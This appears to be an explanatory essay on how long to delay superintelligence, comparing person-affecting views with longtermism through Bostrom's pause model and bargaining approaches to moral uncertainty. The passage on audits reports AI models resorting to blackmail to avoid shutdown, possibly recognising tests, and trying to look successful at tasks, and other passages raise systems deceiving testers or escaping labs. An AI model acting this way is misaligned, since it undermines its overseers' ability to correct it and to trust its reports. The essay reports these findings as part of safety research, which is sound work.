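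- A representative of the average, who adds up everyone's expected years, would ask for a delay of somewhat less than 11 years, based on the world's actual death rate.
- A representative of the median person, who is a little over 30, would ask for about 16 years. Higher death rates in poor countries would shorten this.

If everyone, including children, voted purely on self-interest, the median person's preferred date would beat any other. But a vote doesn't account for how much each person stands to lose. During a 16-year wait, about four in five of today's 83-year-olds would die.

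Choosing a delay only for the people with the fewest years left would harm younger people. It would favor an immediate launch, which would take about 225 years off a 20-year-old's expected life compared with waiting 21 years, the best delay for her. This approach also assumes that remaining years are the right measure of who is worse off, which a supporter of fair innings would deny.

In *Justice between Age Groups*, the philosopher Norman Daniels approaches fairness between young and old by asking how a prudent saver would plan. Someone who expects to live through every age can sensibly accept less medical care at 80 in return for more at 20. But superintelligence would launch only once, so today's 83-year-olds would get nothing back for agreeing to wait. Daniels treats conflicts like this one, between people born at different times, as a separate problem.

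The average is the most defensible basis for a bargain, because it reflects both how many people gain or lose and how much. It still leaves the oldest and sickest worse off than an immediate launch would, so they would have reason to reject the deal unless it offered them something besides speed. A negotiator who insisted on the running example's eight months would mainly represent the old and the ill.

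## Do the safety gains from waiting run out?

A negotiator who wanted a bounded pause could argue for it like this:

- Each extra year of waiting removes less launch risk than the year before.
- Each extra year costs people alive today about the same, because they go on dying of ordinary causes at about the same rate.
- So after some date, further delay costs living people a great deal and gains the longtermist little. The pause should end around then.

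In the running example, launch risk follows this pattern.

| Years waited | Launch risk | Risk removed per year since the previous row | Expected remaining life of people alive today | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | – | 1,120 years | 80.0% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 1.64 points | 1,094 years | 87.8% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.97 points | 1,023 years | 92.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.45 points | 844 years | 95.6% |
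| 29 | 0.9% | 0.17 points | 692 years | 96.2% |

Risk falls about a tenth as fast in the last nine years of the longtermist's preferred delay as in the first five. Those nine years add 0.6 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival and take 152 years off the expected remaining life of people alive today.

### A burst of safety progress

Launch risk in the running example falls by the same proportion every year, so the gains from waiting shrink only because there is less risk left to remove. Bostrom also expects them to shrink because researchers usually solve the easiest problems first, but he expects progress to speed up before it slows down. Until a system capable enough to launch exists, safety researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the system, they can probe it, test ways of overseeing it and use it to speed up their own work.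 He calls this a "safety windfall".

In his multiphase model, the rate of progress can therefore change. Before the system exists, launch risk falls by a moderate 5% or 10% a year. The table shows the rates he assumes in one scenario once the system exists, applied to a launch risk that starts at 20%.

| Period after the system becomes available | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
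|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Next 20 years | 2% | 5.4% |

Bostrom finds that people alive today should pause for 1.3 years in this scenario and launch as soon as the fast progress ends. His calculation assumes moderate discounting, risk aversion and a better life after launch, but the running example's mortality figures give the same answer without these assumptions. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

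With the burst, waiting 1.3 years raises expected remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,215, a gain of about 95 years. The best delay in the running example added only about a year.

However, these rates are assumptions, and most of the pauses in Bostrom's results end exactly when he assumes progress slows. If the period of 25% progress lasted five years instead of one, the best pause would be 2.3 years with the running example's mortality figures.

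Even with the burst, the two views prefer very different dates. A longtermist should still wait 33 years if other extinction risk is 0.1% a year. But waiting 33 years instead of 1.3 only raises humanity's chance of survival from 89% to 92%. In the running example, waiting 29 years instead of eight months raised it from 81% to 96%. Waiting 33 years would also halve the expected remaining life of people alive today, from 1,215 years to 607. If Bostrom is right about the burst, the case for a short pause is much stronger than the running example suggests.

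The danger of waiting could change too. Bostrom worries that systems close to superintelligence might spread bioweapons or provoke a war before anyone launches superintelligence itself. If background mortality doubled, the best pause in his scenario would fall from 1.3 years to less than seven months. He thinks a sudden drop in mortality is less likely, because new medicines need long trials. But if doctors were about to defeat ageing without superintelligence, people alive today could accept a much longer wait.

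### Hurrying first and pausing late

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should move quickly towards a capable system, then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully, because a pause at that point improves safety the most.

Both sides can support the advice to pause once the system is built, but only the person-affecting side has a reason to build it quickly. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, and launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year during that time. The best pause afterwards is then 3.6 months, and the launch carries a risk of 8.2%. If developers could build the system today, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching four years sooner at a risk of 10.5%. A longtermist should reject that plan, because waiting those four years would add only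 about 0.4 points of risk from other causes and remove 2.2 points of launch risk.

The idea of pausing late predates Bostrom's paper. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed it among the reasons people gave her for not slowing AI down. They argued that if safety work is most useful just before the dangerous system arrives, the best plan might be to get as close as possible to that system and then stop. Grace thought many of the reasons on her list were at least partly wrong.

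*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* applies similar reasoning to a company with a lead of one to twelve months over its rivals. The later the company slows down, the more its AI systems can contribute to safety research. By default, it should pause once they can automate both AI research and safety work. It should consider pausing sooner if it can't control systems that capable, or if its lead is large enough for an earlier pause in addition to the default one. This is a plan for bad circumstances, and the roadmap describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely result.

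In Bostrom's model, a system does no harm until someone launches it, so the model leaves out the danger of waiting too long to pause. If a capable system could deceive its testers or escape from the laboratory, the most productive time for safety research would also be dangerous, and pausing late would bring less benefit.

A single company may also lack the time for a late pause. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, supposes that a leading company might have two to nine months to spend on safety. The US government might secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation might allow ten. Even Bostrom's 1.3-year pause is probably too long for one company alone. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with the ten-year plan and 75% if developers make almost no effort. The plans differ in political support as well as time, so these figures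 don't isolate the effect of the extra years.

### Would halting AI also halt safety research?

If safety research needs stronger models to study, stopping all AI progress today would slow that research. Suppose an early halt meant that launch risk fell by 1% a year instead of 10%. People alive today would then gain nothing by waiting, while the longtermist's preferred delay would grow from 29 years to 79. A halt at the wrong stage could therefore widen the gap between the two views and make a compromise harder to reach.

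This question divides even people who want a long delay. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under its Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would keep training stronger systems under joint supervision until the mid-2030s. Once the systems matched the most brilliant humans, the countries would pause, possibly for about ten years, and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The alternative, Plan S, would have them stop developing more capable systems immediately.

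According to the project's test, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Plan S is better if the international deal is likely to last and stronger systems would add more danger than help, while Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and stronger systems would be both safe and useful. Under Plan A, however, countries would keep building computing power during the pause, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this would make any breakdown of the deal more dangerous.

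AI systems already do part of alignment research. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude, the company's AI model, now writes almost all of his team's research code. He argues that people need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude trained other models, without human direction, to reduce common faults.

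This might keep safety progress fast for longer than Bostrom assumes. But Leike also reports little progress in 2025 on tasks whose answers nobody can reliably check. A commenter on his essay added that human scientists correct each other partly because they make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Research of this kind could seem to advance quickly while missing the most important faults.

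### The case for a very long pause

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a few years would not be nearly enough. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. Bostrom notes that they suggest guiding the world through the transition with a team of genetically engineered geniuses, which would presumably take decades to create.

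Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about facts. Even if launch risk starts at 99%, the best pause in his scenario is only 6.3 years, because he assumes six years of work would cut the risk to 40%. Anyone who thinks today's methods cannot work on a superintelligence will reject that assumption.

Suppose instead that ordinary research achieves nothing, and safety depends on a conceptual breakthrough that would cut launch risk to 1%. If the breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year, the gains from waiting never diminish. Anyone who had good reason to start waiting still has the same reason after ten years without success, so a fixed end date makes little sense.

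With a launch risk of 20% and the running example's other figures, people alive today should wait only if the breakthrough has at least a 10% chance of coming each year. If launch risk is 50%, a 2.4% chance each year is enough, although the average wait would be about 40 years. At 95%, almost any chance is enough, so people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares should want a very long pause even on a strict person-affecting view. A longtermist who puts launch risk at only 20% should wait for a breakthrough with a 0.4% chance of coming each year.

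In practice, ten years of failure would also suggest that the breakthrough was less likely than people had hoped. That might persuade those who care mainly about the living to stop waiting, but a longtermist would need far more evidence.

Other dangers still limit how long a longtermist should wait. Astral Codex Ten argues that the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decline will grow while alignment research makes AI safer, and concludes that the delay should last decades rather than centuries. In the running example, the limit is 29 years, when waiting another year would reduce launch risk by about 0.1 points and add the same amount of risk from other causes.

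### How fast is safety improving?

The evidence so far is indirect. Anthropic audits its models by having one AI system place them in situations that might provoke misbehaviour, such as an imminent shutdown, while another judges what they do. Leike reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, misbehaved much less in these audits than the Claude models released in May, and that Opus 4.5 did better still in November. The tendency to take harmful actions such as blackmail to avoid shutdown fell almost to zero after researchers trained against it.

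A model might do well in an audit only because it recognises the test. Leike thinks this explains little of the improvement. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the final model was less aware and better behaved.

Other findings are less encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, found that training a model on cases resembling a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalized better.

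Researchers also disagree about how well behaved current models are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most of them as "pretty well aligned". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that they often try to look as if they have succeeded at a task. It doesn't interpret this as deliberate sabotage, but it predicts that the problem will end in catastrophe if nobody solves it.

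The audits don't show how fast launch risk is falling, because they measure misbehavior by weaker models in situations that people can still understand. Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode". The rate of a fault can fall to zero in an audit without any part of launch risk falling to zero.

The models also became more capable between audits, so the results don't show how much safer a pause would make a launch. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) concludes that newer models are better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with their abilities. Audit results could therefore keep improving while the danger from the next system grows.

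The audits do show that researchers can correct some faults within months once they can measure them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* similarly argues that gradual progress lets researchers learn from each model instead of having to succeed on the first attempt. This gives some support to the burst of progress Bostrom describes. It is weaker evidence against the need for a breakthrough, because the hardest faults may be ones that nobody can measure. If so, progress during a pause might be rapid at first, while researchers fix the measurable faults, and then slow down with serious ones remaining.

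### What the last few points are worth

Diminishing returns alone can't settle the dispute, because a gain that looks small to one side may be very large to the other. The last nine years of the 29-year delay add only 0.6 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. But if survival means an expected 100 trillion future lives, that gain is worth about 600 billion lives, more than 70 times the number of people alive today. A longtermist would give up that gain only for something worth more, or to avoid a worse result.

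The shrinking gains do make intermediate waits more attractive than a simple split. In the running example, a ten-year wait gives the longtermist 72% of the improvement in survival that comes from waiting 29 years instead of eight months, while imposing only 23% of the loss that a 29-year wait would impose on people alive today. The longtermist would still prefer 29 years, but has good reason to accept ten if holding out for more might mean getting only eight months.

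## How can moral views bargain with each other?

In the running example, a ten-year wait secures most of what matters on each view. Whether that is a reason to choose it depends on how to act when moral views disagree. Philosophers have mostly studied this as a problem for one person who is unsure which view is right, which they call moral uncertainty. For example, a minister who must decide when superintelligence may launch might have 60% credence in a person-affecting view and 40% in longtermism. Even if she knew exactly how dangerous each launch date would be, she could still be unsure how much future generations count.

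Greaves and Ord argue in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that everyone should be uncertain about population ethics. They point to impossibility theorems showing that a theory can avoid one implausible conclusion only by accepting another.

### Favourite theories and expected value

The simplest rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. The minister would then launch after eight months. But Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result of this rule depends on how finely she divides the theories. If she splits her 60% credence in person-affecting views into 35% for presentism and 25% for necessitarianism, longtermism becomes her favourite theory and she should wait 29 years, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

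She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it. But both rules ignore how much is at stake. If she had 51% credence in a theory on which an option is slightly better and 49% in a theory on which it is catastrophic, the first theory would outweigh the second.

The most popular rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, does take stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an action according to a theory. For each option, the minister multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, defend this rule against both of the simpler ones. But it requires a common scale for comparing theories, and philosophers disagree about whether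 one exists.

### Why longtermism tends to win

Suppose the minister does find a common scale, on which a year of life has the same value in both views. In the running example, waiting 29 years instead of eight months takes about 429 years off the expected remaining life of each of eight billion people, or 3.4 trillion years in total. It also raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. If survival means an expected 100 trillion future lives of 80 years each, that gain is worth about 1,200 trillion years of life.

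Waiting 29 years instead of eight months gains about 350 times as much on the longtermist view as it loses on the person-affecting view, so anyone with more than about 0.3% credence in longtermism should prefer the longer wait. A minister who can choose any date should wait 19 years if she has 1% credence in longtermism, and almost 28 if she has 10%. If the future were larger, both waits would be even closer to 29 years.

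Greaves and Ord show that this pattern is general. As the number of lives at stake grows, the rule increasingly favours what the total view recommends, even for people who think that view is probably false. The same happens with critical-level views, which count a new life as an improvement only if its well-being is above a set level.

Charitable giving raises the same problem. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines a donor with 60% credence in total utilitarianism, which favours work on existential risk, and 40% in a person-affecting view, which favours fighting poverty. The rule would send all the money to work on existential risk, even if the donor had only 1% credence in total utilitarianism. Many people would rather split the money. Critics call it fanaticism when someone acts on a theory they barely believe because its stakes are so large. This objection is the main reason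 philosophers have looked for a rule based on compromise.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2006 and developed the idea with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide.

The minister's parliament would have 60 person-affecting delegates and 40 longtermists. Under majority voting, the 60 could choose eight months. Newberry and Ord prefer a system in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, because it gives even a large majority a reason to negotiate. Without a deal, the minister would have a 60% chance of launching after eight months and a 40% chance of waiting 29 years. Under that lottery, people alive today would have an expected 949 more years of life, and humanity would have an 87% chance of survival.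 A ten-year wait would raise those figures to 1,023 years and 92%, so all 100 delegates should prefer it.

If the delegates found no compromise, a lottery might select an option that almost nobody supported. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes actually wins. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they don't.

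A more serious problem is that a parliament's choices can be inconsistent. With three theories of equal weight, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect, but think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting it.

The parliamentary model is also vague. The forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls it "under-specified" and invites readers to formalise it. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) offers a precise model that uses bargaining without voting.

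### The Nash formula

Their model has five parts:

- The players are the moral theories in which a person has some credence.
- The options are the actions open to her, including lotteries between them.
- A function u for each theory measures how good each option is according to that theory. The value of a lottery is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- Her credence in each theory, p, is that theory's weight.
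- The disagreement point, d, is the result if bargaining fails. An option is acceptable only if every theory ranks it at least as high as d.

With two theories, she should choose the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂.

Each bracket is one theory's gain from the bargain. The formula is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, a weighted version of one that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Nash showed that only his solution meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out:

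- Changing the units in which one player measures value makes no difference.
- No other option is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.
- Players in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the players would not have chosen makes no difference.

Unequal credences replace the third condition.

The formula favours options that benefit both sides because it multiplies gains instead of adding them. With equal weights, gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12.

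Multiplication also removes the advantage of large stakes. If the future contained a million times as many lives, the longtermist's gain from every option would be a million times as large. Every option's score would rise by the same factor, so the best option would stay the same. The result also doesn't depend on how finely the minister divides her theories, because the exponents of two theories that agree are added together.

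### The shared second-best

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the formula with three options. Option A is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second. Option B is worth 0.7 to each. Option C is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. If bargaining fails, the outcome is worth 0 to both.

Under the formula, A and C each score 0 because one side gains nothing. With equal credences, a coin toss between them gives each theory an expected gain of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. B scores 0.7 whatever the credences are, because the exponents add up to 1. The only serious alternatives to B are lotteries that mix it with A or C.

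| Credence in the first theory | Score of B | Best available score | What the formula selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | B |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 | B |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.72 | Two-thirds chance of B, one-third of A |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.79 | One-third chance of B, two-thirds of A |

B wins whenever credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. The upper limit comes from comparing B with a lottery that gives a small chance of A and otherwise B. For each percentage point of that chance, the second theory loses 1% of its gain and the first adds only about 0.43% to its own. The lottery is better than B only if credence in the first theory is more than 1/0.43, or about 2.3, times credence in the second, which means above 70%.

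Maximising expected choiceworthiness would also select B over this same range if the two theories' numbers were on the same scale. But if the second theory's stakes were a million times larger, maximising expected choiceworthiness would select C even for someone 99.999% sure of the first theory. The Nash formula would still select the options shown in the table.

The running example has a similar structure. If each view's preferred date scores 1 on that view and 0 on the other, a ten-year wait scores 0.77 on the person-affecting view and 0.72 on the longtermist view. If the only options were eight months, ten years and 29 years, and each side got 0 without an agreement, the formula would select ten years for any credence in the person-affecting view between 28% and 77%.

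### One bargain or several?

In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. According to total utilitarianism, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, but giving the money to reducing extinction risk matters much more. According to common-sense morality, giving it to homeless people is slightly better, but not killing matters much more.

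| | Kill one person | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reducing extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The first number in each pair is the value to the utilitarian theory. If Jenny considers both choices together, the formula's solution is to let two people die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each theory. If she settles them one at a time, its solution is to toss a coin for each. The expected value is then 0 for both theories, and there is a one-in-four chance that she kills someone and also gives the money to the cause that is less important under the utilitarian theory.

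Bargaining over everything at once would avoid this, but nobody can plan every choice of a lifetime in advance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that stopping anywhere short of that is arbitrary, a problem expected choiceworthiness doesn't have when the choices are independent. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person has a natural place to stop, since she should bundle together everything she can decide now. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once. A minister could likewise settle the launch date and spending on safety research together, but not every later decision about AI.

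Bargains can also link choices made at different times. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes two theories with equal credence and two rounds of spending, where each round matters mainly to a different theory. If the theories split the money equally in both rounds, each gets a value of 750. If each controls the round that matters more to it, each gets 1,100.

### How much should the stakes count?

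The Nash formula can reflect that one choice matters more than another under the same theory, as it does in Jenny's case, but not that a choice matters more under one theory than under another. Suppose the minister had to launch after either eight months or 29 years, and failure to agree would give each side its worse date. The formula's solution would be a lottery with a 60% chance of eight months, whether survival secured a thousand future lives or 100 trillion.

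A longtermist can fairly object that this ignores the most important fact about extinction, which is how much is at stake. Even people who dislike fanaticism often want stakes to count for something. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who only slightly prefers the taste of meat and has 40% credence that eating it is as bad as cannibalism. It seems reasonable for that person to eat vegetables, even though they think that view is probably false.

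Bargaining also doesn't rule out fanaticism altogether. A theory with 1% credence can still get the outcome it ranks highest if, by the other theory's standards, failing to agree would be a hundred times as bad as giving in.

Lotteries raise a different problem. The Nash formula depends only on an option's expected value to each theory, so it can treat splitting a donation between two charities as no better than tossing a coin for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) goes further and calls the Nash solution irrational. When two people want the same indivisible item, the solution is to toss a coin for it, even though the solution would not give the item to either person outright. The paper argues that a rational decision-maker would leave a choice to chance only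 if she were indifferent between the results. This objection is weaker for the pace of AI, because a ten-year wait is better for both views than a coin toss between their preferred dates.

Attitudes to risk can also distort the result. In one of Lloyd's examples, a theory with 60% credence gets only half of a donation budget because it is more averse to risk than its rival. A person-affecting view with the risk aversion Bostrom considered might lose influence in the same way, for a reason unrelated to its plausibility.

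In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. That version puts theories on a common scale by giving their values the same spread, for instance by counting each theory's best option as 1 and its worst as 0. This keeps a theory from dominating because of its large stakes, and it requires no bargaining. In the running example, if the minister gives the two views equal credence and can choose any wait between eight months and 29 years, this version favours about ten and a half years. Longtermism therefore dominates when the minister adds up raw numbers of lives, but not under every version of expected choiceworthiness.

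In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt soften their earlier verdict, writing that bargaining is not obviously superior but "neither is it clearly inferior".

### Giving each theory its own resources

Kaczmarek and colleagues base their own account on a market. They imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and can't decide between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to such a split. If she has 60% credence that deworming is five times as good and 40% credence that soup kitchens are five times as good, she would have to give every dollar to deworming.

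On this account, an imaginary representative of each theory owns a share of Jane's resources equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like, or make deals that benefit both sides. If Jane has little credence in a theory, its representative controls only a small share and so can't take over, however high the stakes are according to that theory.

Deals between moral views matter when separate spending would be wasteful. Suppose Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people wrongs them. The representative of total utilitarianism would pay for fertility treatment and the representative of anti-natalism would pay for contraception, so their efforts would cancel out. Both views would do better if the money went to bed nets against malaria. In the paper's example, separate spending is worth 0 to each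 side, and spending everything on bed nets is worth 3 to each. The representatives choose among possible deals using the Nash solution, which here puts all the money into bed nets.

### Can two views share a launch date?

The pace of AI development can't be split between moral views the way a donation can. If 60% of companies launched early and the rest waited, everyone would still face the risk of the early launch.

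Averaging the two views' demands doesn't solve the problem either, because the answer depends on what the minister averages. Weighted by her 60% and 40% credences, the two preferred dates average 12 years from now. But the two preferred levels of launch risk average 11.6%, and in the running example the risk reaches that level after only about five years. The idea of proportional shares gives no reason to prefer one average over the other.

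For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The winner decides, but the representatives can make a deal before the draw. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. One view counts all the animals equally, while the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries.

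With equal credences, the lottery has an expected value of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 on the first view and 9 on the second, so the representatives agree to block neither.

The tickets produce the same lottery as the parliament in the minister's choice, and both representatives would again prefer a ten-year wait to that lottery. The account can therefore support a compromise over pace, but only by turning shares of resources into chances of deciding the outcome. It then loses much of its appeal, since dividing a budget gives each theory something for certain. If no deal were possible, the minister would have to leave the launch date to chance. One of the three philosophers finds such lotteries plausible, while another finds them "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the draw, which for the minister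 would be the person-affecting view's eight months.

Proportional shares are more useful for dividing money and effort, but a foundation that spent 60% of its budget lobbying for speed and 40% lobbying for delay would largely be paying to oppose itself. The representatives of both views might prefer to spend the whole budget on research that makes launch risk fall faster, because a safer launch would then be possible sooner.

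### Should moral theories negotiate at all?

Supporters of bargaining think moral uncertainty calls for a compromise between moral theories rather than choosing the option with the highest expected value. Two people can reach a deal without first working out whose happiness counts for more. Similarly, a compromise between moral theories doesn't require a common scale for comparing them.

Plant also argues that moral uncertainty differs from ordinary risk. It doesn't seem a mistake to give up saving one life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. But it does seem a mistake to give up saving that life to convert someone to a religion that has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, even if its truth would make the conversion as good as saving a billion lives. Expected choiceworthiness treats the two cases alike. Its defenders can reply that the second case seems worse only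 because people can't take such a religion seriously enough to give it even a one-in-a-million chance.

The most basic objection is that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be wronged by being ignored. So if the person-affecting view is false, fairness does not require the minister to give it any weight in choosing the launch date. The minister wants to do what is actually right, and a deal acceptable on both theories may not be the best way to do that.

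The bargaining metaphor also leaves gaps. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree, so whoever builds the model has to choose this disagreement point. Plant notes that bargaining has trouble explaining why anyone should study ethics. If a philanthropist expected study to raise her credence in one theory from 40% to 50%, the other theory's representative would oppose it. The example is a little odd, because someone who expects to reach 50% credence should already have it. But representatives who are each certain of their own theory still have no reason to find out which one is true.

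The case for bargaining is therefore fairly weak when one person is unsure which view is right. Like bargaining, expected choiceworthiness with equal spreads stops longtermism from taking over, and it leads to a similar compromise in the running example. The case is stronger when different people hold the two views. These people have their own interests and can refuse a deal, and there is a fact about what happens if they do. The weights in the formula then stand for the parties' bargaining power instead of one person's credences.

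## What happens if no agreement is reached?

When real parties bargain, the deal depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree. It rules out any option that either side likes less than that outcome, and it also affects each side's bargaining strength. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that a side with little to gain from an agreement is in a stronger position because it can more easily refuse.

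Suppose that, in the running example, someone launches superintelligence today at a risk of 20% if talks fail. People alive today could then expect another 1,120 years of life. Launching on their ideal date, eight months from now, would add less than a year, so they have almost no reason to make concessions. They would refuse any wait longer than about 1.4 years. The longtermist wants a much longer wait but could not get it by bargaining over dates alone.

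Now suppose that both sides hold the same moral views as before, but a treaty already prohibits any launch for the next 29 years. The longtermist has her preferred date without an agreement and can refuse any earlier one, although an earlier launch could add centuries to the lives of people alive today.

### What failure could mean

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for the disagreement point between moral theories, and each has a counterpart in the dispute over AI.

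One candidate gives each view the worst result it could get on the Pareto frontier, the set of options from which neither side can gain without the other losing. In the running example, the frontier is every wait from eight months to 29 years. People alive today would get the 692 years they could expect from a 29-year wait, and humanity would get the 81% chance of survival from launching after eight months. No launch date could produce both results, so this candidate can serve only as a point of comparison.

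Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show why it is better to leave out options that are not on the frontier when setting the disagreement point. They imagine Abdullah, who is choosing between three reasonable grant proposals when a fourth arrives, for migraine research that would inject rats with one random chemical after another. Both moral theories he takes seriously rank it below giving cash to poor communities. Yet if the disagreement point were the worst of all the proposals, adding this one could change his choice among the other three. In the case of AI, the option to leave out is never launching, which is far worse on both views than any wait on the frontier.

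Another possible fallback is the credence-weighted lottery from Newberry and Ord's moral parliament. With equal credences, the lottery is a coin toss between eight months and 29 years. No government would decide when to launch superintelligence by tossing a coin, but two evenly matched parties face a similar gamble if the winner of the next election will set the launch date.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention "doing nothing", or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. A donor who does nothing keeps her money, but with AI the phrase is ambiguous. If governments do nothing, companies go on competing and launch when they can, whereas nobody launches if the companies do nothing. Each side can therefore describe the default it prefers as doing nothing.

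The last candidate is what would happen by default in the real world, which was in dispute in late 2026. Bostrom attributes the speed of development largely to technical difficulty and to investment driven by competition. A race could also make the launch more dangerous, because a developer that stops to test its system may lose its lead. In the running example, suppose a race would raise the risk of launching today from 20% to 30%.

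### From eleven months to 29 years

The table shows the wait that the Nash formula gives for each disagreement point when both views have equal weight. In every row, the risk of an agreed launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| If there is no deal | Expected remaining life without a deal | Humanity's chance of survival without a deal | Agreed wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone launches today at 20% risk | 1,120 years | 80% | 0.9 years |
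| A race leads to a launch today at 30% risk | 980 years | 70% | 4.1 years |
| Nobody ever launches | 40 years | 0% | 5.8 years |
| A coin toss decides between the two preferred dates | 906 years | 89% | 10.6 years |
| Each view gets its worst result on the frontier | 692 years | 81% | 10.6 years |
| A moratorium lasts 29 years | 692 years | 96% | 29 years |

The survival figure for never launching is zero because a constant risk of 0.1% a year from other causes would eventually destroy humanity.

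Each side's moral premises, risk estimates and weights are the same in every row, yet the agreed wait ranges from eleven months to 29 years. Someone who knew everything about population ethics and AI safety still could not say which wait the two sides should settle on without knowing what would happen if they made no deal.

A more dangerous race would be bad for both sides, but it would lengthen the wait they agree on. People alive today would lose 140 years of expected life if talks failed, so the longest wait they would accept rises from 1.4 years to 12.5. The agreed wait soon levels off as the danger grows, reaching only six years even if a race were certain to kill everyone. In that case, both sides would lose everything without a deal, so the bargaining formula is based on proportional changes. Waiting ten years instead of six would reduce expected remaining life by 5.5% while raising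 the chance of survival by only 3.7%.

When the two views have equal weight, the coin toss and the worst results on the frontier lead to the same bargain, a wait of 10.6 years, because both treat the views evenly. Each view then gets about 75% of the difference between its worst and best results on the frontier. If the person-affecting view has 75% of the weight, the wait falls to about seven years with the worst results as the disagreement point, and to about five with the lottery. The wait is shorter with the lottery because the extra weight counts twice, in the formula and in the odds of winning.

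The disagreement point can also make the weights almost irrelevant. If failure to agree means a launch today at 20% risk, even a 99% weight on longtermism produces a wait of at most 1.4 years. If it means a 29-year moratorium, the wait is 29 years even if longtermism has only 1% of the weight. The same is true of any default on the frontier. If the law sets the launch for exactly ten years from now, for example, every other date is worse for one side, so the parties will settle on ten years unless they can trade something besides time.

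### When talks stall

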